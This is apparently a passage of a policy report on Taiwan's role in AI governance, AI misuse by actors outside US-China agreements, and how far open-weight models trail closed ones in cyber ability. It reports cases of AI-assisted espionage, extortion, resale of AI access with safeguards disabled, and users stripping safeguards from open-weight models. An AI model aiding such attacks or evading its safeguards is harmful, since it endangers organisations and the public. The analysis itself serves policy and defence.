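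Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. Its staff test language models for qualities including accuracy, safety, privacy and fairness. The centre's work is similar to that of the institutes in the international network, but it has less access to unreleased frontier models than the American and British institutes.

Taiwan also tests Chinese AI apps. In November 2025 its National Security Bureau reported that five of them, including DeepSeek's, collected too much personal data and gave politically biased answers. Other governments may find these tests useful, because Taiwanese testers read Chinese and know which political claims to look for. But Taiwan is a party to the dispute, so another institute should repeat the tests before anyone relies on them.

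### Arrangements that have let Taiwan take part

Taiwan joined APEC in 1991, along with China and Hong Kong. APEC calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood, and Taiwan takes part under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meetings instead of attending. At the 2025 summit in South Korea, all 21 members adopted a joint initiative on AI, which makes APEC one of the few forums where the United States, China and Taiwan have accepted the same text on AI.

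The arrangement still gives the host some power. In late 2025, Taipei complained that China, the APEC host for 2026, was adding political conditions to Taiwan's attendance.

Computer security offers a closer precedent for AI incidents. Emergency response teams from both China and Taiwan belong to a regional network, the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT), which runs a yearly drill for its members. The members are technical teams, and Taiwan's are listed under "Chinese Taipei". An AI warning could follow a similar route, although sharing a notice about malicious software is much less sensitive than explaining an attack on a port during a military exercise.

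Nuclear inspections may be the most useful example for an agreement on AI chips. Taiwan lost its place in the International Atomic Energy Agency after the 1971 vote, but the agency kept inspecting Taiwanese reactors under an agreement with Taipei and Washington. The agency describes its relations with the island as non-governmental. The inspections have lasted half a century, presumably because Beijing also wants to be sure Taiwan is not building a bomb.

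Taiwanese companies can join some technical bodies without going through a government. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, helps write mobile phone standards alongside Chinese companies such as Huawei. Taiwan and the United States also run joint training workshops for officials from other countries, and Japan, Australia and Canada have joined as partners.

Even Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, treats Taiwan with caution. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement with the United States in January 2026, and TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reported that it attended the June summit as a non-signatory. The State Department called Taiwan a "vital partner", according to TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China*. But Taiwan was not among the ten signatories of the November declaration, although its factories make most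 of the chips the group wants to protect. The other members have no formal relations with Taipei and may not want to sign alongside it.

### Whether Taiwan's seat could cost China's

The practical case for including Taiwan is strong. A register of AI chips would need records from Taiwanese factories. In a case like the port failure at Kaohsiung, a direct warning would reach Taipei sooner than one sent through Washington. Taiwanese testers could also help check models in Chinese, including for dangerous answers that an English test might miss.

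One argument against seeking a formal seat for Taiwan is that it might add too little to be worth a long quarrel. American officials can pass on technical guidance, much of which is public anyway, and TSMC can report its chip sales to a customer or regulator whether or not Taiwan is a member. Beijing might also punish smaller members that voted to admit Taiwan, and they have less protection than the United States.

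The most serious objection to giving Taiwan a seat in an international AI body is that Beijing would leave or never join. China matters more than Taiwan to any limit on frontier AI, since Chinese companies build models near the frontier and Taiwanese companies do not. Governments that insisted on including Taiwan could end up with a more principled agreement that did not cover the second-largest AI power.

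The argument for excluding Taiwan to secure Chinese cooperation is stronger for some international bodies than for others. China is already outside the testing network, so leaving Taiwan out secures no Chinese cooperation there now. It might preserve the chance of China joining later, but nobody has shown that an invitation to Beijing is close. By contrast, an agreement to limit training runs would achieve almost nothing unless China took part from the start.

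Beijing has accepted Taiwan's participation in APEC and APCERT, where members do not have to be states and Taiwan uses a name that avoids any claim to independence. But both arrangements date from 2003 or earlier. Beijing has since become much less willing to accept Taiwan even as an observer, so it might reject a new arrangement despite these precedents.

The order of invitations could also matter. If the testing network admitted Taiwan first, Beijing would have to accept Taiwan's membership in order to join, and might demand its removal. If China joined first, it could block Taiwan's admission, at least if the members decided by consensus. APEC avoided both problems by admitting them together. The testing network could admit both to a single working group at the same time by inviting laboratories instead of governments, with Taiwan's evaluation centre listed under "Chinese Taipei".

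Taipei might refuse that name, which many Taiwanese dislike, or accept it only if the group did useful work. If Beijing refused to let its laboratories attend, the members could still invite Taiwanese laboratories as guests for particular tests and keep a place open for Chinese ones. They should not promise Beijing a veto over those guests, because that would give China control over a group it had not joined.

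## How actors outside an agreement could misuse AI

Leaving a country out of AI rules could make misuse easier in four ways:

- The country has no duty to restrict dangerous models or to investigate people who abuse them.
- It receives no warning when an AI system or a group of hackers threatens it.
- Developers and users who dislike the rules can move there.
- Rival blocs may withhold evidence that would identify an attacker.

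An attack by an outsider does not prove that exclusion from the agreement caused it. Most of the outsider attacks reported in 2025 and 2026 would probably have been no harder to carry out if the attacker's government had joined. The main exceptions involve open-weight models.

### Who misuses AI

Some of the clearest cases involve criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software, links a further Anthropic report on misuse, from September 2026, to 37 separate labels for groups or operations. Such cases are evidently no longer rare, although a company can count only the ones it detects.

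There is less evidence of terrorists misusing AI. American investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had used an AI chat program to research explosives. He lived in California, so his case did not result from any country staying outside AI rules.

States outside the US-China talks also misuse AI. Anthropic found North Korean workers using its models to get remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and France has accused Iran of a large cyberattack that may have involved AI. Firms in third countries are more likely to supply attackers than to carry out attacks themselves. They rent out servers or resell access to models, often without knowing what their customers do with them.

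Bessent has presented misuse by non-state groups as a danger to both the United States and China. During the Beijing summit in May, he said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, to disrupt financial markets. Shortly before the September summit, Bessent told CNBC he wanted both governments to agree on the main risks, including non-state hackers and runaway agents.

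*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relays a Nikkei report, based on anonymous sources, that AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American agenda for that summit. According to Reuters, Washington wanted AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop an attack from spreading. Criminals are a convenient subject because the two governments can discuss them without accusing each other. But the proposal would cover only laboratories in the two countries.

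### Outsiders without duties

In October 2026 hackers interfered with refrigerators at about 700 French supermarkets and several public blood banks, spoiling large amounts of food. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. World Journal reports that the Paris prosecutor is investigating one of the Guard's cyber units and its commander, citing the hackers' use of Persian and internet addresses in Iran. Iran denies responsibility.

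Iran is not part of the US-China talks, but voluntary international norms already applied to it. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed, without a vote, a set of norms under which states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. If France is right, those norms did not restrain Iran, and a promise about AI probably would not have either in a year when Iran was at war with the United States and Israel.

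Duties to help investigators would be more useful in a country whose government had no part in the attack. Hackers often rent servers abroad. If the host country has promised to help, investigators can ask its police to secure the records before the hackers delete them.

### Missing warnings

On 2 November similar attacks disrupted more than 100 shops in several European countries, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ*, which lists nine countries besides France. It is unclear whether the same hackers were responsible. All nine countries belong to the European Union, whose national cyber response teams have a network for sharing warnings. China's Ministry of State Security had published an article about the French attacks on 28 October, with advice on passwords and remote access.

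The warnings existed, so exclusion does not explain why those shops were unprepared. Either the warnings did not reach the shops or the shops did not act in time.

Taiwan is not part of the US-China incident channel, so it could lose hours in an accident like the hypothetical one at Kaohsiung. But there seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone was able to misuse AI because an international warning was missing. This is the weakest of the four mechanisms on present evidence, though victims may not know what another government could have told them.

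### Moving to places with fewer rules

Criminals move when governments put pressure on them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in April 2025 that scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of which use AI to write messages and create fake faces, were spreading to Africa and the Pacific as police raids increased. They were escaping the police rather than AI rules, but AI rules could have the same effect if police enforced them well.

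A small AI company can also move to another country quickly. Manus, the maker of a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, reportedly in part because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Nothing suggests that Manus intended to misuse AI.

Many users do not need to move, because they can rent or steal access to AI from home. In February 2025 Microsoft named four men, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and accused them of using stolen logins to sell access to its AI services with the safeguards disabled.

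Limits on compute can slow the training of new models, but they would not stop a gang from running an old one. The American rule of November 2026 on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example, covers only large amounts, and misusing a finished model takes far less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

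### Evidence that rivals keep to themselves

On 12 November Bessent said that the Iranians had used a Chinese model, which he did not name, in the cyberattacks on French supermarkets, and called this "probably the worst of all worlds", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. In Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, the Chinese academic Hu Qimu objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence and accused him of using the attacks to discredit Chinese technology.

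Later reporting complicated Bessent's claim. *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* (2026), from the Israeli news site Ynet, says that researchers found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, an American model, but no proof that any model carried out the attacks. The hackers seem to use software that connects to several companies' models through one interface, so they could have used both American and Chinese models.

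AI could have helped the attackers without carrying out the attack itself. Claroty, an Israeli security company, used AI to reproduce about six months of research on industrial cooling systems in 28 minutes. Claroty sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The developers' records might settle part of the argument. If the hackers used a model on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to find their requests. Washington can ask Anthropic to search for them but has no agreed way to ask a Chinese company, and Beijing has little reason to help prove Bessent right. If the hackers downloaded a model and ran it themselves, no developer has records of their requests.

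France named a suspect without knowing which AI model the hackers had used, if any. The dispute between Washington and Beijing therefore did not enable this attack or prevent France from attributing it. But the dispute could encourage later attacks if attackers expect the two powers to argue about whose model was used instead of comparing evidence.

### Influence campaigns against Taiwan

Taiwan's National Security Bureau said in April 2025 that it had found more than half a million "controversial messages" on social media so far that year, and that Beijing was using AI to help write and spread them. In January 2026 it put the totals for 2025 at about 2.3 million messages and more than 45,000 fake accounts. Beijing rejects such accusations. The totals do not show how many of the messages AI wrote or how many people believed them.

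In June 2025 the American company OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that wrote comments attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. Two months later researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, about a system for profiling people and writing posts to suit them. The documents also mentioned work aimed at Taiwan before its 2024 election. GoLaxy rejected the account. OpenAI's lead investigator said the operations his team had found did not generally get more attention by using AI.

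China, the suspected sponsor of these campaigns, takes part in the US-China talks, so Taiwan's exclusion from them does not explain why the campaigns happen, though it may slow the response. AI developers can see who is asking their models to write hundreds of political comments, and Taiwanese researchers can see where the comments appear and which local disputes they exploit. Combining this information would identify a campaign sooner. Taipei can arrange this directly with American companies, but not with Chinese ones.

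### How much time a limit on closed models would buy

If the United States and China agreed to keep their most dangerous closed models from the public but did not restrict open-weight models, people who wanted to misuse the closed models' abilities would have to wait until an open-weight model matched them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of May 2026, open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months. To measure the lag in cyber skills, AISI matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller number of long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks but only one from November 2025 on the long attacks. Those two comparisons produced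 AISI's range of four to seven months.

Other estimates are close to this. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months using 291 offensive cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, released GLM-5.3 in August.

If a closed model gained a dangerous ability on 1 January, an open-weight model would have the same ability four to seven months later, between 1 May and 1 August. Its users could then remove most of its safeguards. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the most advanced models within about a year, so by the following January users might not need to rent a server. The agreement would have delayed wide access by only months.

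If Washington and Beijing froze closed models entirely, open-weight models could reach the frozen level after four to seven months and then pass it. The two governments would then be holding back their own companies while outsiders moved ahead, and they would soon have to widen the agreement or abandon it.

#### A test case from 2026

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, they would have matched these two between August and November.

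GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos in one Anthropic test, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts compared with Mythos's 14%, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete only three of 13 complex simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

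Open-weight models seem to take longest to catch up on the hardest tasks. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. AISI warns that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the April jumps.

Even so, the models already available have considerable abilities. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

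#### What could lengthen the delay

The delay depends on how far behind open-weight models are and how fast they improve:

delay in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month.

Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points on its capability index, so a four-month lag corresponds to progress of 2 points a month.

One way to slow that progress is to restrict distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. On 8 September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they depend on distillation. If blocking it reduced progress to 1.5 points a month, the delay would grow from four months to a little over five, and if it halved progress, the delay would grow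 to eight.

Developers could also wait before publishing a model's parameters. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters within 11 days. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. A compulsory six-month wait would lengthen a delay of four to seven months to ten to 13 months, and let testers find dangerous abilities while the developer could still withdraw the model.

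Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025, researchers at AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it that material. Cyber skills would be harder to filter out because they overlap so much with ordinary programming.

A delay of years would probably require both countries to regulate open-weight developers. Its length would then depend on the best developer elsewhere. For example, a developer 20 points behind and gaining 1 point a month (both figures are invented) would take 20 months to close the gap. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Washington could not achieve such a delay without Beijing, and Beijing would be asking its companies to give up a popular way of winning customers.

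#### What defenders lose and gain

Limits on open-weight models would also hurt people who protect networks. Metz describes in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to help win a three-month contest to find flaws in real networks. Defenders can also run these models on their own computers, without sending sensitive data to the developer.

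AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A bank that needs three months to repair the flaws a new closed model reveals would finish before an open-weight model caught up. A hospital that needs a year would be exposed for five to eight months. Helping the hospital make repairs faster would shorten that exposure, as would slowing down open-weight models, and it would not require China's cooperation.

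### Misuse by states inside the talks

The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage was attributed to China, which would be a party to any US-China agreement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September of that year. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the tool carried out 80% to 90% of the work and that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

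Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes described information it found as secret when it was already public. Some outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its conclusions.

These hackers got access even though Anthropic did not offer its services in China. Anthropic stopped them because it could see the activity on its own servers and close the accounts. Nobody could have done that if the hackers had been using a downloaded model.

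Hackers linked to the Chinese state now seem to use open-weight models widely. Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue* cites research by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which found that the hackers favour DeepSeek because it is capable and has few safeguards. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese state-sponsored groups had more than doubled their attacks by handing routine work to open-weight models. TeamT5 has good access to evidence because these groups attack Taiwan, but it also has a stake in the dispute.

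A US-China agreement might restrain some of this if both governments promised not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals and power grids. A ban on AI-assisted espionage is less realistic because it would be hard to verify, and both governments would have to give up intelligence they want about each other.

### Whether more members would help

Criminals do not join international agreements, and the one who extorted 17 organisations would not have cared whether his country had signed one. A country's membership matters because its government could arrest him. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian business group, with running forced-labour scam compounds. He stayed free until Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. Although both the United States and China had reasons to pursue him, his arrest depended on the country where he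 lived.

Adding members to an agreement can weaken its rules, because governments that shelter hackers may join only if it imposes no obligations on them. These governments could also learn from shared warnings what investigators know about the hackers.

A rule on releasing dangerous models can be strict and has to include only the few countries with developers near the frontier. Police cooperation has to include many countries, especially those with large hosting industries, but each needs to make only modest commitments, such as answering requests quickly and preserving records. If one treaty covered both, governments with no frontier developers would have a chance to weaken the rule on releases.

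### When exclusion is the cause

Excluding an actor from an agreement causes misuse when that actor controls something an attacker needs, such as a model, a server or a safe place to live, and the actor's government would have withheld it as a party to the agreement.

| Case | What the attacker needed | Would including the outsider have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | A closed American model | No, the suspected sponsor was a state inside the talks |
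| French refrigerators, 2026 | Poorly protected equipment, perhaps with help from AI | Probably not, if Iran ordered the attack |
| Influence campaigns against Taiwan | Models and fake accounts | Not in preventing them, but perhaps in identifying them sooner |
| Scam centres that move abroad | A government that tolerates them | Yes, if the new host enforced the rules |
| A dangerous open-weight model from a developer outside the rules | The model's parameters | Yes, but only before release |

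Open-weight models differ from the other cases because one developer outside the agreement can be enough to make a dangerous model public. If nine of ten capable developers kept their dangerous models private and the tenth published the weights of its own, anyone could download them, including people in the countries that had signed.
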